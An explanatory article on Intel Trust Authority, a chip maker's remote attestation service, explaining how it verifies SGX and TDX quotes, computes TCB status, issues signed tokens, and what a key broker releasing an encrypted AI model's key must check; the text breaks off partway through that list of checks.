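# Intel Trust Authority and the independence of a chip maker's attestation service

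## What is Intel Trust Authority, and what problem was it built to solve?

Intel Trust Authority is an online service run by the chip maker Intel. It checks whether a remote computer is running the expected software inside hardware-protected memory, then issues a signed statement of the result. Intel announced it in May 2022 under the code name Project Amber and opened it to general use in September 2023. The service is for organisations that process sensitive data on machines they do not control, usually a cloud provider's.

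Suppose a company has built an AI model, encrypted the file, and wants to run it on a rented server. The server needs the decryption key, but once the company sends it, both the key and the decrypted model sit in the server's memory, where an administrator could ordinarily read them. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), points out that encrypting disks and network traffic does not help, because the data is in use. Before sending the key, the company needs to know that the server's operator cannot read the memory, and that the software inside is the software it chose, not an altered copy that writes the key to a log file. Intel released a working demonstration of this case in April 2024, according to the service's release history, *What's new* (Intel, 2025). In the demonstration, a key server sends the key to an encrypted AI model only after Trust Authority has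 checked the machine.

### What the hardware can prove

The company's protection comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or graphics chip (GPU) that shields its memory from the machine's operator and can prove what it is running. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

Intel's older TEE technology is Software Guard Extensions (SGX). It protects part of one application in a region of memory called an enclave, which excludes even the operating system. Developers have to split the application and adapt the sensitive part to the enclave's restrictions, which takes a good deal of work. Antipov considers that work reasonable for a small critical component but a real burden across thousands of virtual servers.

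Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the newer technology, protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain (TD). The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among many customers, cannot read the trust domain's memory. Existing programs run in a trust domain with little change, but the protected boundary includes a complete operating system, so the customer has to trust far more code than a small enclave would hold.

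AI workloads do much of their computing on GPUs, which the CPU's TEE does not cover. A confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100 in confidential computing mode, protects the data it processes and produces its own attestation evidence.

A TEE protects malicious code just as well as honest code, so shielded memory alone would not answer the company's question. The hardware therefore also takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code or configuration that the machine loaded, and changing even one byte changes the hash. The machine puts the measurements and the versions of the platform's security components into a signed statement called a quote. The signature can be traced through a chain of certificates to Intel. Someone then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that the intended software should produce. A match shows that the machine loaded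 exactly that software. It does not show that the software is good, and software with a bug that leaks the key can still match.

### Who checks, and how the answer travels

Intel takes its vocabulary for this process from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that sets out a general architecture for remote attestation, the giving and checking of such evidence. The architecture has three main roles:

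- The **attester** is the environment that gives evidence, here the TEE on the rented server.
- The **verifier** checks the evidence.
- The **relying party** acts on the result, and in the example this is the company's key server.

Trust Authority acts as the verifier, according to Intel's *Attestation overview*, although Intel also supplies client software that helps the attester collect its quote. The service receives the quote and verifies the signatures. If the customer has set rules for which results are acceptable, called an appraisal policy, the service applies them. It then issues an attestation token as a JSON Web Token, a common format for short signed messages that other software can read. The token's signing certificate traces back to Intel's certificate authority.

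Intel's *Attestation patterns* describes two ways for the token to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester, here the application on the rented server, collects a quote, sends it to Trust Authority with a list of policies to apply, and gets a token back. It then presents the token to the key server, as a traveller presents a passport. In the simplest case, the key server never contacts Intel's service for a decision. It validates the token and its signing certificate, reads the contents, and decides for itself.

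In the background check model, the relying party, here the key server, communicates with both the rented machine and Trust Authority. The key server challenges the machine, typically with a nonce, a one-time value that shows the answer is fresh. The machine returns a quote containing the nonce. The key server forwards this quote to Trust Authority, names the policies it wants applied, and receives the token directly.

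The relying party makes the final decision either way. After a background check, the key server still has the original quote, so it could in principle check the quote with other tools or send it to a second verifier. With a passport, it ordinarily has only the token, so it depends on the verifier having checked the quote honestly.

The attester can add its own data to the evidence, and Intel notes that this is frequently an encryption key. The key server can then use that key to encrypt the model's decryption key, so that only the holder of the matching private key, inside the TEE, can open it. Without some binding of this kind, the machine's operator could let a genuine TEE pass the check and try to intercept the model's decryption key on its way in.

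Attestation also helps protect keys when login credentials are stolen. A key management system, such as the company's key server, normally releases keys to anyone with valid credentials, including a thief. With an attestation token, the system can also check the machine making the request. Some key management systems can't read Intel's tokens, so customers who use them have to build an intermediary that validates the token, fetches the key and passes it on. They must then secure that intermediary too.

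### Why take the job away from the cloud provider?

This architecture does not specify who runs the verifier. A cloud provider can run it, which is convenient for customers who already rent machines there. But the TEE exists to keep the provider's own administrators out, and the provider would then be the one reporting that it works. If the provider were dishonest, or an intruder controlled its systems, its verifier could issue a valid token for an unprotected machine, and a key server that received only the token could not detect this.

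Intel set out to remove this conflict of interest. When it announced Project Amber, Intel (2022) argued that third-party attestation helps provide "objectivity and independence", and promised a service that would operate independently of whoever hosts the workload. Rao, the Intel vice president responsible for security architecture, tied the idea to "zero trust" in the launch post, *Intel Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability*. Zero trust is the security doctrine that no system should get access just because of where it is or who owns it. On that view, whoever supplies the infrastructure should not also assess its trustworthiness. The current documentation calls the service a "neutral third-party verifier".

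Intel also makes a more practical argument for using a single verifier. Each cloud has its own attestation arrangements, so a customer that uses several must otherwise maintain separate code and policies for each and reconcile the results. With one verifier, the customer can apply the same policy in its own data centre and on several clouds, and can move a workload without rewriting the checks. This benefit is real, but it doesn't depend on neutrality, because any verifier with enough coverage would provide it, whoever ran it.

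The word "independent" needs more care than Intel's marketing gives it. Two separate properties are in play:

- **Independence from the host** means that the company hosting the workload does not run the verifier.
- **Independence from the chip maker** means that the company that made the processor does not run the verifier.

Trust Authority gives a customer who rents from Microsoft or Google a verifier that is independent of the cloud provider. For SGX and TDX, it cannot offer independence from the chip maker, because Intel designed the processor. Intel also acts as what RFC 9334 calls an endorser, a party that vouches for evidence. In the example in Intel's glossary, the company's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) confirms the key that identifies an SGX processor. Intel's verifier then checks the quote, and a certificate traceable to Intel backs the token.

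When a verifier run by the cloud provider checks an Intel TEE, it is independent of the chip maker but not of the host. A customer who runs its own verifier gets both kinds of independence, though the processor's certificates still come from Intel. Host independence matters less to a company that runs everything on its own hardware, since it is its own host. An outside verifier is then mostly useful for convincing others, such as a business partner asked to send data to those machines.

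### From Project Amber to a free service

Intel had been checking quotes for customers well before Project Amber. Its earlier service, the Intel SGX Attestation Service, used a signature scheme called EPID and served SGX only. Intel shut it down on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lives and that newer ones do not support it. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* had offered users a choice between Trust Authority and Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), Intel's open-source libraries with which anyone can check SGX and TDX quotes. So a customer has never strictly needed Trust Authority to verify an Intel TEE, but the service saves them the work of building and running a verifier.

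Intel introduced Project Amber at its Vision event on 10–11 May 2022. It planned a customer pilot for the second half of that year and general availability in the first half of 2023. Intel said the first version would cover its own TEEs, with others to follow. The service reached limited availability in August 2023 and general availability in September, slightly later than planned, under the name Intel Trust Authority.

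The service launched as a paid product. According to CRN's *Intel Launches Service To Verify Proper Handling Of Sensitive Data* (2023), it was part of chief executive Pat Gelsinger's effort to earn more from software and services. The first named customers were the security vendors Thales and Zscaler. Thales planned to use the service so that its data security platform would decrypt customers' sensitive workloads only inside a TEE. Zscaler wanted to verify the connectors through which its users reach private applications. TDX was barely on the market. Some cloud providers had custom chips that supported it, but the processors for general buyers were not due until that December.

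For a time Intel sold the service under the Tiber brand, as Intel Tiber Trust Authority, and the service agreement dated 12 June 2025 still uses that name (Intel, 2025). Current documentation uses the name Intel Trust Authority again. Amber, Tiber and the present name all refer to the same attestation service.

Also in June 2025, Intel made subscriptions free for customers using TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, with conditions on who gets support. The change fits awkwardly with Intel's 2023 revenue plan, but it does fit the aim stated on the current product page, which is to help cloud providers and software vendors adopt confidential computing faster. They would need processors to do so, and Intel makes them.

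### What the service covers now

Coverage has grown well beyond SGX and TDX. The dates below come from Intel's release history.

| Technology | Stage reached | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and Intel TDX | General availability | September 2023 |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU, alone or together with TDX | General availability | September 2024 |
| Virtual TPM on Microsoft Azure | General availability | October 2024 |
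| Physical TPM, with logs of startup and of files run later | General availability | November 2024 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Preview, in Intel's Pilot environment only | First offered June 2024; public preview on Azure May 2025 |

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a secure component, often a separate chip, that holds keys and records what a computer loaded as it started. A virtual TPM does the same in software. Neither is a TEE, because a TPM can report on a machine without hiding the machine's memory from its operator. The company with the encrypted model therefore couldn't use a token based on TPM evidence alone to confirm that the operator can't read the model in memory.

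GPU support is relevant to the case for Trust Authority because an AI model is likely to run on both a processor and a GPU. Trust Authority can take evidence from a trust domain and an H100 in one request and report on both in one token, which Intel calls composite attestation. NVIDIA also runs a hosted verifier for its GPUs, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Work on a common format for combined results continues. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a July 2026 draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes an all-or-nothing rule under which the relying party releases its secrets only if the verifier has established that all the components belong together. Otherwise, an attacker could pair a genuine protected processor with a substituted GPU.

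The most interesting gap in Trust Authority's support is AMD's SEV-SNP, a rival to TDX that also protects whole virtual machines. On an AMD processor, Trust Authority would be independent of both the host and the chip maker, since Intel would be neither. But support for SEV-SNP has stayed in preview, and Intel's current documentation doesn't list AMD among the supported technologies. Customers residing in the People's Republic of China cannot use the service.

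The service itself has had few updates recently. Intel's release history lists free subscriptions and some policy features in June 2025, and the next entry, from November 2025, concerns tools for tracking hardware through the supply chain. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025) covers Trust Authority's information security management up to 4 September 2026, but this kind of certificate concerns how Intel manages security, not whether any given token is correct.

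On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that it will drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Existing SGX platforms will be supported into the early 2030s. The change affects Trust Authority because the service checks SGX enclaves for customers and also relies on SGX itself. Intel runs the service's token-producing components inside SGX enclaves, which lets customers audit them. Intel will eventually have to rebuild those components on another technology or keep them on ageing processors.

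## How does the service check an SGX or TDX quote?

A quote may come from a machine that an attacker controls, so Trust Authority has to check whether a genuine Intel processor produced it, how well patched the machine is, and whether the quote belongs to the current request. In the earlier example of the company with the encrypted AI model, the company's software now runs in a trust domain on the rented server and needs a token before the key server will release the decryption key.

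### From the trust domain to Intel's API

The software in the trust domain uses Intel's attestation client, which has at least two parts. A connector communicates with the service over encrypted HTTPS, and an adapter collects evidence from one kind of TEE. Intel publishes the source code of both. A typical TDX request goes through five steps:

1. The client requests a nonce from Trust Authority. The service signs each nonce it issues, so it can later confirm that the nonce is one of its own.
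2. The client combines the nonce with any data the software wants to attach, such as a public key, and hashes the result. The hash goes into a 64-byte field called the report data.
3. The trust domain passes the report data to the TDX module, a piece of Intel-signed software that manages the trust domains on a machine. The module has the processor produce a local report, which contains the measurements, the versions of the platform's security components and the report data.
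4. The quoting enclave, an SGX enclave that Intel wrote and that runs on the host, checks the local report and signs it. The signed report is the quote.
5. The client posts the quote, the nonce and the attached data to Trust Authority's API, using the customer's API key.

Trust Authority could not verify the local report alone. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), a review by IBM researchers, explains that the processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. The key never leaves the processor, so only that processor can check the code. Because the quoting enclave runs on the same processor, it can have the code checked there and then replace it with a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can verify.

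TDX therefore depends on SGX, even for a customer who never writes an enclave. Processors after Diamond Rapids will need another component to sign TDX quotes unless Intel keeps SGX for its own enclaves.

An SGX request differs mainly in the third step, where the application's enclave gets its local report directly from the processor, without a TDX module. The quoting enclave then signs the report in the same way.

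The nonce is optional, and the Google Cloud walkthrough in Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) turns it off. Without a nonce or some other fresh value in the attached data, someone who had recorded an old quote could submit it again.

### How the signature leads back to Intel

The server's operator could generate a key pair and use it to put a valid signature on a false quote. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave on a genuine Intel platform. A chain of certificates provides that evidence.

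When the quoting enclave is set up, it generates a key pair, called the attestation key, for signing quotes. It sends the public half to another Intel-written enclave on the same machine, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. That enclave confirms that the request comes from a legitimate quoting enclave on the platform, then signs the public key with the platform's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel (2025), in an overview of TDX, describes the certification enclave as signing the quotes, but Cheng and colleagues give a more detailed account in which it signs only the key and the quoting enclave signs the quotes.

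The PCK in turn needs a certificate, which Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) provides. A server with several processors must first register by sending Intel a manifest signed with keys derived from the processors' hardware keys. Intel checks that the processors and their security versions are in good standing. It also derives the PCK's public half from root keys in the manifest, so it handles secret key material for those platforms. An intermediate authority, either the Processor CA or the Platform CA, issues the certificate, and both authorities chain to Intel's SGX root certificate.

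PCS also publishes the other data a verifier needs: revocation lists, the identity of the current quoting enclave, and tables of security versions. Together with the certificates, this data is called collateral. Intel signs it, so a verifier can detect changes even in a copy that a data centre stores locally. The signature doesn't show whether a copy is recent, so the version tables also carry an issue date and a next-update date, which are a month apart in Intel's examples. Trust Authority always uses the latest version data from PCS.

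### The checks, in order

Cheng and colleagues describe the checks that any remote party should make on a TDX quote, and Intel's PCS documentation adds details of the quoting enclave and the version tables. The checks below follow the chain from the quote up to Intel, then cover the platform and the request. A verifier could run them in another order and reach the same result.

1. **The quote's signature.** The verifier checks it with the attestation public key that comes with the quote. If anyone has altered a measurement since the quoting enclave signed, this check fails.
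2. **The attestation key.** The verifier checks that the platform's PCK signed this key. A key pair that the operator made up would fail here.
3. **The PCK certificate.** The verifier checks the intermediate authority's signature on the certificate. It also reads the platform's model code and component versions from the certificate, for use in the seventh check.
4. **The Intel root.** The chain must end in Intel's root certificate, which the verifier must already hold. An attacker can build a perfectly consistent chain that ends in a root of their own.
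5. **Revocation.** The verifier looks for the platform's certificate in Intel's revocation lists. A certificate that Intel has withdrawn still has a valid signature, so only the list exposes it.
6. **The identity of the quoting enclave.** The verifier compares the enclave's author, product number and configuration with the values that Intel publishes, then looks up its version. In one of Intel's examples, version 6 of the SGX quoting enclave is up to date and version 5 is not.
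7. **The TCB level.** The verifier compares the platform's component versions with Intel's table for that model and reads off a status.
8. **The report data.** The verifier hashes the nonce and the attached data that came with the request, and compares the result with the report data inside the quote. A mismatch means that someone has changed the data, or paired it with a quote made for another request.

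The seventh check returns one of several statuses, and the service can still issue a token when the status is poor. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) includes a sample TDX result from a platform with the status OutOfDate and six security advisories against it. Trust Authority reports the status and lets the customer decide whether to accept it.

The eight checks don't establish whether the trust domain runs the right software. According to Intel's list of claims, a TDX token can show whether the trust domain's initial build matches reference values published by cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft. However, that build is mainly firmware. If the customer wants measurements compared with reference values it chooses, it has to put those values in an appraisal policy. Intel returns a token even when no policy matches, unless an error occurs. An attacker who rents a genuine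 TDX machine and loads their own software can therefore pass every check and receive a valid token, though it will contain measurements that the customer should refuse.

### What the measurements cover

A TDX quote has separate measurements for Intel's module, the virtual machine as first built, and the software that loaded afterwards. An SGX quote has fewer, because an enclave contains only part of one application.

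| TDX measurement | What it covers | Nearest SGX counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Intel's TDX module | None, since SGX has no such module |
| MRTD | How the trust domain was built and its initial contents, mainly its virtual firmware | MRENCLAVE, which covers an enclave's code, initial data and layout |
| RTMR0 | The configuration of the virtual firmware | None |
| RTMR1 | The operating system's loader and kernel, with the boot parameters | None |
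| RTMR2 | Applications that the operating system measures | None |
| RTMR3 | Reserved for special uses | None |

The hypervisor builds the trust domain by adding pages of memory one at a time. Because the customer doesn't trust the hypervisor, the TDX module measures the pages. For each one, it hashes the address and then the contents, in blocks of 256 bytes, and adds the results to a measurement called MRTD. If the hypervisor swapped two pages, MRTD would change even if their contents stayed the same. Once the hypervisor finalises MRTD, nobody can add to it.

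MRTD mostly covers firmware, so it gives no information about which kernel the firmware went on to load. The four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) record that. Each starts at zero, and software in the trust domain can change it only by extending it:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new measurement)

Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The firmware measures the kernel before handing over control, so a malicious kernel starts running too late to remove the record of its own loading.

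You can't tell from a register's final value what went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log of each step. On Google Cloud, Trust Authority replays the log by repeating the hashes in the logged order and checking that they produce the RTMR values in the quote. An edited log would produce different values. The customer's policy can then check the kernel's hash in the log.

On Azure, the log belongs to a virtual TPM instead. Trust Authority checks the TPM's evidence with a key that appears in the data attached to the TDX quote, which ties the TPM to that trust domain.

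SGX also has two values for an enclave's author and version. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of the author who signed the enclave. The security version number is a counter that the author raises after a security fix. With these, the key server could accept any enclave from a given author at security version 5 or later, and an ordinary update wouldn't require a new reference value. But the key server then has to trust everything that author signs under the same product number.

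TDX also records a signer and a security version, but for Intel's module rather than the customer's virtual machine. TDX customers must usually compare exact hashes, although they can rely on secure boot to check the kernel's signature.

The quote also shows whether a TEE runs in debug mode. Debug mode gives the host access to the trust domain's memory, so a genuine quote can still describe an environment with no protection.

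### How a public key in the report data protects a secret

Before the key server encrypts a secret with a public key attached to the evidence, it has to verify that the key came from the trust domain. The report data links the key to the trust domain.

Suppose the company's software generates a key pair inside the trust domain. It keeps the private key in protected memory and gives the public key to the attestation client as attached data. The client hashes the public key with the nonce, and the hash goes into a 64-byte field in the report and then into the quote. Many public keys are too big for that field, so the client has to send the key alongside the quote. Trust Authority checks that the key matches the hash in the quote and copies the key into the token. The key server can then use the public key to encrypt the model's decryption key.

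Suppose the server's operator intercepts the request and substitutes their own public key. The hash of the new key doesn't match the report data, and the operator can't change the report data without invalidating the quote's signature. The operator could start another trust domain with software that presents the substituted key, but its measurements would differ from the reference values. If the operator instead ran an exact copy of the company's software, the copy would generate its own key pair and keep the private key inside the trust domain, where the operator couldn't read it.

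The same binding can secure a whole connection. Cheng and colleagues describe a server in a trust domain that puts the hash of its public key in the report data and embeds the quote in the TLS certificate it presents when opening an encrypted connection. The client checks the quote and the hash before it sends anything. An attacker with a compromised server can't forward the client's challenge to an uncompromised machine and present that machine's quote as their own, because the quote contains the hash of a different key.

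This protection depends on how the measured software handles the key. The quote shows that software in the trust domain supplied the hash, but not where the key came from. If the software imports a key pair that the operator also has, or writes the private key to a shared disk, the hash will still match.

Intel's documentation gives two different hashes for the report data. For TDX, Intel specifies SHA-512, whose 64-byte output fills the field. In a general note on the same page, Intel instead specifies a SHA-256 hash of the attached data in the lower 32 bytes. The note doesn't name a technology, and the SGX entry gives no hash. The note probably describes SGX, because it would contradict the TDX entry if it applied to ordinary TDX requests. On Azure, the client's SHA-512 hash goes into one field of a larger block of data that Azure defines. Intel's client handles these differences, but a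 developer who writes their own client has to produce the right hash or the last check will fail.

### How Intel computes the TCB status

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. For SGX and TDX it includes the processor, its microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update), the system firmware and Intel's own enclaves. Apart from the processor's circuits, which are fixed at manufacture, most of the TCB can be updated. Each updatable component has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a security problem.

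For each platform model, PCS publishes a list of TCB levels, with the newest first. A level is a set of minimum version numbers and a status. Intel sets out the comparison as follows:

1. Read the platform's model code from its PCK certificate and fetch the list for that model.
2. Start at the top of the list. Compare the 16 component versions in the certificate, and the version of the Provisioning Certification Enclave, with the minimums for that level.
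3. For TDX, also compare the TDX component versions in the quote.
4. If every number is at least as high as the minimum, take that level's status. If even one is lower, move down to the next level.
5. If no level matches, the platform's TCB level is unsupported.

For newer TDX modules, the verifier makes an additional comparison. It finds the entry for the module's version and works down that entry's separate list of levels.

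A platform can lose its UpToDate status without any change to the machine. In the following invented example, which uses only three components, the machine has microcode version 4, TDX module version 2 and certification enclave version 11 throughout.

| Intel's list | Microcode | TDX module | Certification enclave | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, top level | 4 | 2 | 11 | UpToDate |
| January, next level | 3 | 1 | 11 | OutOfDate |
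| June, top level | 5 | 2 | 11 | UpToDate |
| June, next level | 4 | 2 | 11 | OutOfDate |
| June, lowest level | 3 | 1 | 11 | OutOfDate |

In January the machine meets all three minimums at the top level, so it is UpToDate. In June Intel fixes a flaw in the microcode and publishes a new list. Intel calls this a TCB recovery. The machine's microcode is now one version short of the top level, so the machine matches the next level down and becomes OutOfDate, although it still runs what it ran in January. The flaw was there in January too, but Intel's list didn't yet reflect it.

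One old component is enough to lower the result. A second machine with microcode 5 but TDX module 1 would fail to match the first two June levels and would match the lowest. The first machine's operator has to install the new microcode and obtain a PCK certificate that reflects it to restore the machine's status. On a server with several processors, the operator may also have to send Intel an updated manifest.

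Intel's *Platform TCB* defines six statuses that Trust Authority can report:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest firmware and software, and no known security advisories apply |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The patches are current, but some vulnerabilities need changes to the software in the enclave or trust domain |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The patches are current, but some vulnerabilities need a change to the platform's hardware configuration |
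| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The patches are current, but the platform needs both kinds of change |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks patches that the latest TCB recovery requires |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks those patches and also needs a change to its hardware configuration |

A platform can have the status SWHardeningNeeded even if the customer has already hardened its code, because the platform's version numbers don't show changes to that code. In the PCS documentation, Intel says that hardening "may be needed".

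PCS also has a seventh status, Revoked, for a platform that Intel no longer considers trustworthy, but Trust Authority's list omits it. A policy that lists accepted statuses is therefore safer for a customer than one that lists rejected ones.

The status also depends on when a verifier applies a new list. PCS offers an "early" version, commonly available on the day Intel discloses the vulnerabilities, and a "standard" version, which is the default and commonly follows 12 months later. Intel applies each new TCB recovery in Trust Authority as soon as it is published, which suggests that the service uses the early version. A customer who checks the same quote with DCAP and the default setting could see UpToDate for another year, and each result would be correct for the list used.

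Intel describes a status other than UpToDate as relatively common after a TCB recovery, because cloud providers need time to patch their fleets. It expects some customers to accept an older platform for a limited period, and one of its example policies allows seven months from the platform's TCB date. The customer has to weigh interrupting its service against the risk of running on hardware with published flaws.

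Eventually Intel stops servicing a processor and no longer assesses it for vulnerabilities. From the first TCB recovery after that date, Intel gives the platform no positive status, even if no new flaw has been discovered in it.

### What a valid quote leaves open

The company's software can still have bugs even if its measurements match. The measurements will also still match after someone exploits a bug, because MRTD and the boot measurements record what the machine loaded, and the attack changes the program while it is running. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX adds no protection against attacks that redirect a program's execution, so the owner of the trust domain has to provide it.

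Customers can extend measurement beyond startup. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a way to record files in an RTMR as the operating system uses them. This can reveal an unexpected program file, but it may miss an attack that works entirely in memory.

Intel's own components can also have flaws. Intel reported that a joint security review of TDX with Microsoft examined 29 attack vectors and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of these broke the protection that TDX promises by letting an attacker either forge a trust domain's attestation data or take over the TDX module completely. A machine with such a module could produce a quote with the expected measurements and a valid signature. The TCB status would not show a problem until Intel knew about the flaw, fixed it and raised the minimum version.

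The UpToDate status covers only fixes that attestation can detect. Intel counts a fix as enforced when attestation can detect whether it is present and gives a different result if it is missing. A platform can therefore be UpToDate and still lack a fix that doesn't change its version numbers.

Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module and of DCAP, so outsiders can look for flaws. But a customer who has read the source must still trust that the signed module on the server was built from it. The module's hash, MRSEAM, confirms this only if someone can rebuild the module from source and get the same hash.

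The checks also depend on attackers being unable to extract secrets from the processor. According to Cheng and colleagues, the TDX threat model excludes fault injection and attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a platform's attestation key in one of these ways could sign a quote with any measurements, and the quote would pass the signature and certificate checks until Intel revoked the platform's certificate.

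## What does an attestation token say, and what must its recipient check?

After Trust Authority checks a quote, it puts the results in a signed attestation token. In the example of the company with the encrypted AI model, the key server uses this token to decide whether to release the decryption key. Intel's signature shows that Trust Authority issued the token and that nobody has changed it since. But Intel also signs tokens for unpatched machines and for machines running unknown software, so the key server has to read the token's contents to determine whether the machine is acceptable.

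### What a token contains

An attestation token is a JSON Web Token, which has three blocks of text separated by full stops. The header identifies the signature algorithm and the signing key. The body contains the results as named statements, called claims. The signature covers both the header and the body. Intel doesn't encrypt any of this, so anyone who has a token can read it, and software requesting one shouldn't include secrets in its request.

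By default, Intel signs tokens with PS384, an RSA signature scheme that uses the SHA-384 hash. A customer can instead request RS256, an older RSA scheme that uses SHA-256. Intel offers RS256 to reduce computation and to accommodate systems that don't support PS384. Tokens that pass through Intel's adapter for Microsoft Azure Attestation use RS256 because existing Azure applications are designed for it. Trust Authority signs nonces only with PS384.

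The claims fall into five groups:

| Group | Examples | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time and issuer | `iat`, `nbf`, `exp`, `iss`, `jti` | When Intel issued the token, how long it is valid, which service issued it, and its unique ID |
| Verifier | `verifier_nonce`, `policy_ids_matched`, `policy_ids_unmatched`, `verifier_instance_ids` | The nonce from Intel, the results of the customer's policies, and which components of Intel's service took part |
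| Platform | `attester_type`, `attester_tcb_status`, `attester_tcb_date`, `attester_advisory_ids` | The kind of TEE, how well patched it is, and which Intel security advisories apply |
| Environment | `tdx_mrtd`, `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr3`, `sgx_mrenclave`, `tdx_report_data`, `dbgstat` | What the TEE loaded, what data it attached, and whether it is in debug mode |
| Customer-defined | `policy_defined_claims` | Whatever names and values the customer's own policy adds |

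A customer can use an appraisal policy to have Trust Authority evaluate some of these claims. For SGX and TDX, Intel lists 16 claims that a policy can use, including the TCB status, the debug flag and the main measurements. The list leaves out the report data and the data that the software attached, so a policy can't check whether a token answers the key server's own challenge. The key server has to check that itself.

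### Finding the key that signed the token

The header contains two claims that help the recipient find Intel's public key: `kid`, the key's ID, and `jku`, a web address where the recipient can download the keys. The obvious way to write the software is to download the keys from that address, pick the one with the right ID and use it to check the signature.

Software written that way would accept a forgery. An attacker could generate a key pair, write a token with perfect results, put the address of their own server in `jku`, and sign the token. The recipient would download the attacker's public key and find the signature valid.

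Intel recommends that the recipient download the signing certificates from Trust Authority's known address and take only the key ID from the token. An attacker can copy a genuine key ID into a forged token but can't produce a matching signature without Intel's private key. Trust Authority has separate addresses for its US and EU regions, so the recipient must know in advance which region its tokens come from. The recipient should also decide in advance which signing algorithms to accept, because a forger also writes the token's header and could name a weaker algorithm there.

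### A valid token for an unpatched machine

Intel's documentation of June 2026 includes a sample token for a trust domain with NVIDIA GPUs. These are the main claims on the CPU side:

| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iat` and `nbf` | 1781642537 | Intel issued the token at 20:42:17 UTC on 16 June 2026, and it was valid at once |
| `exp` | 1781642837 | The token expired 300 seconds later |
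| `dbgstat` | disabled | The trust domain is not in debug mode |
| `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | The platform lacks required patches |
| `attester_tcb_date` | 14 May 2025 | The date of the platform's TCB level |
| `attester_advisory_ids` | Six advisories | Intel's published notices that help explain the status |
| `cvm_compliance_status` | not_provided | The token reports no match with a cloud provider's reference value |
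| `attester_runtime_data` | A nonce and a public key | Data that the software attached to its request |

A program that checked only the signature and the expiry time would have accepted this token during those five minutes. Yet the platform's TCB date was 13 months old when Intel issued the token, too old even for Intel's lenient seven-month example policy. Trust Authority leaves the recipient to decide whether a TCB date is too old, so issuing the token wasn't a mistake.

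Before it refuses, the recipient can look up the six advisories on Intel's security site and judge whether the flaws affect its workload. The token also lists the version numbers of the platform's components, which can show the operator what to update.

The sample contains no policy results at all. Intel includes the list of matched policies only when a policy has matched, and the list of unmatched ones only when a policy has failed. A request that names no policy would produce neither list, so a recipient can't treat the absence of failures as a pass. (Intel notes that its samples omit some claims, so the example doesn't prove that nobody applied a policy.)

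A valid signature is therefore only a reason to believe the report, and the report may be unfavorable. In a review of TDX 1.5, Google makes the same point about Intel's verifier and its own, saying that customers can delegate verification but "must ultimately own that decision".

### One key release, step by step

Intel's demonstration with an encrypted AI model shows where this decision takes place. The demonstration uses the passport model and consists of a workload in a trust domain and a key broker between the workload and the system that stores the keys (Intel, 2024).

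1. The workload creates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It collects a quote with the public key attached and sends both to Trust Authority.
3. Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a token that contains the public key.
4. The workload sends the token to the key broker and asks for the model's decryption key.
5. The key broker compares values in the token with the reference values in its own release policy. If they all match, it requests the decryption key from the key management system, which applies a separate policy of its own.
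6. The key broker encrypts the decryption key with a new symmetric key, then uses the public key from the token to encrypt the whole response.
7. The workload opens the response with its private key, recovers the decryption key and decrypts the model.

The demonstration is for learning, not production. Intel warns that the key management system in the demonstration isn't secure, and the setup keeps passwords in a plain file and doesn't check the key broker's TLS certificate.

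In a real deployment, the key broker should make eight checks in the fifth step, before it requests the key. It should verify the token's signature first, because the token's contents are unreliable until the signature has been verified.

1. Verify the signature with a key from Intel's known address. If the key broker skips this, the server's operator can write a token by hand, insert a public key of their own and collect the model's key. They wouldn't even need a TEE.

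2. Check that the current time falls between `nbf` and `exp`. Without this check, a token stays usable forever. A token from before Intel disclosed a flaw would still show the platform as UpToDate. With a lifetime of five minutes, the key broker also needs an accurate clock.

3. Check the nonce. A fresh token can still rest on an old quote. The `verifier_nonce` claim contains a nonce that Intel issued, which the key broker may never have seen before. If the key broker wants proof that the quote answers its own request, it has to send the workload a random value to attach. The runtime data in Intel's sample has a field for this, but the value there, "aaaaa", is only a placeholder.

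4. Take the public key from the token, and encrypt the response with that key and no other. Suppose the key broker instead used a key that arrived alongside the token. Anyone who copied a valid token could then attach their own key and receive the model's key in a form they could open. Intel's standard token has no claim that names an intended recipient, so a copied token would work at any server that accepts such tokens until it expires. The name of the claim that contains the key varies: JSON data appears in `attester_runtime_data` and binary data in `attester_held_data`, while on Azure the first of these contains Azure's own data and the customer's JSON goes in `attester_user_data`.

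5. Refuse any TEE in debug mode. Otherwise its host could read the model's key straight from memory.

6. Compare the TCB status, the TCB date and the advisories with what the company is willing to accept. A key broker that skips this would release the key to the machine in Intel's sample. As in an appraisal policy, it should list the statuses it accepts and refuse all others.

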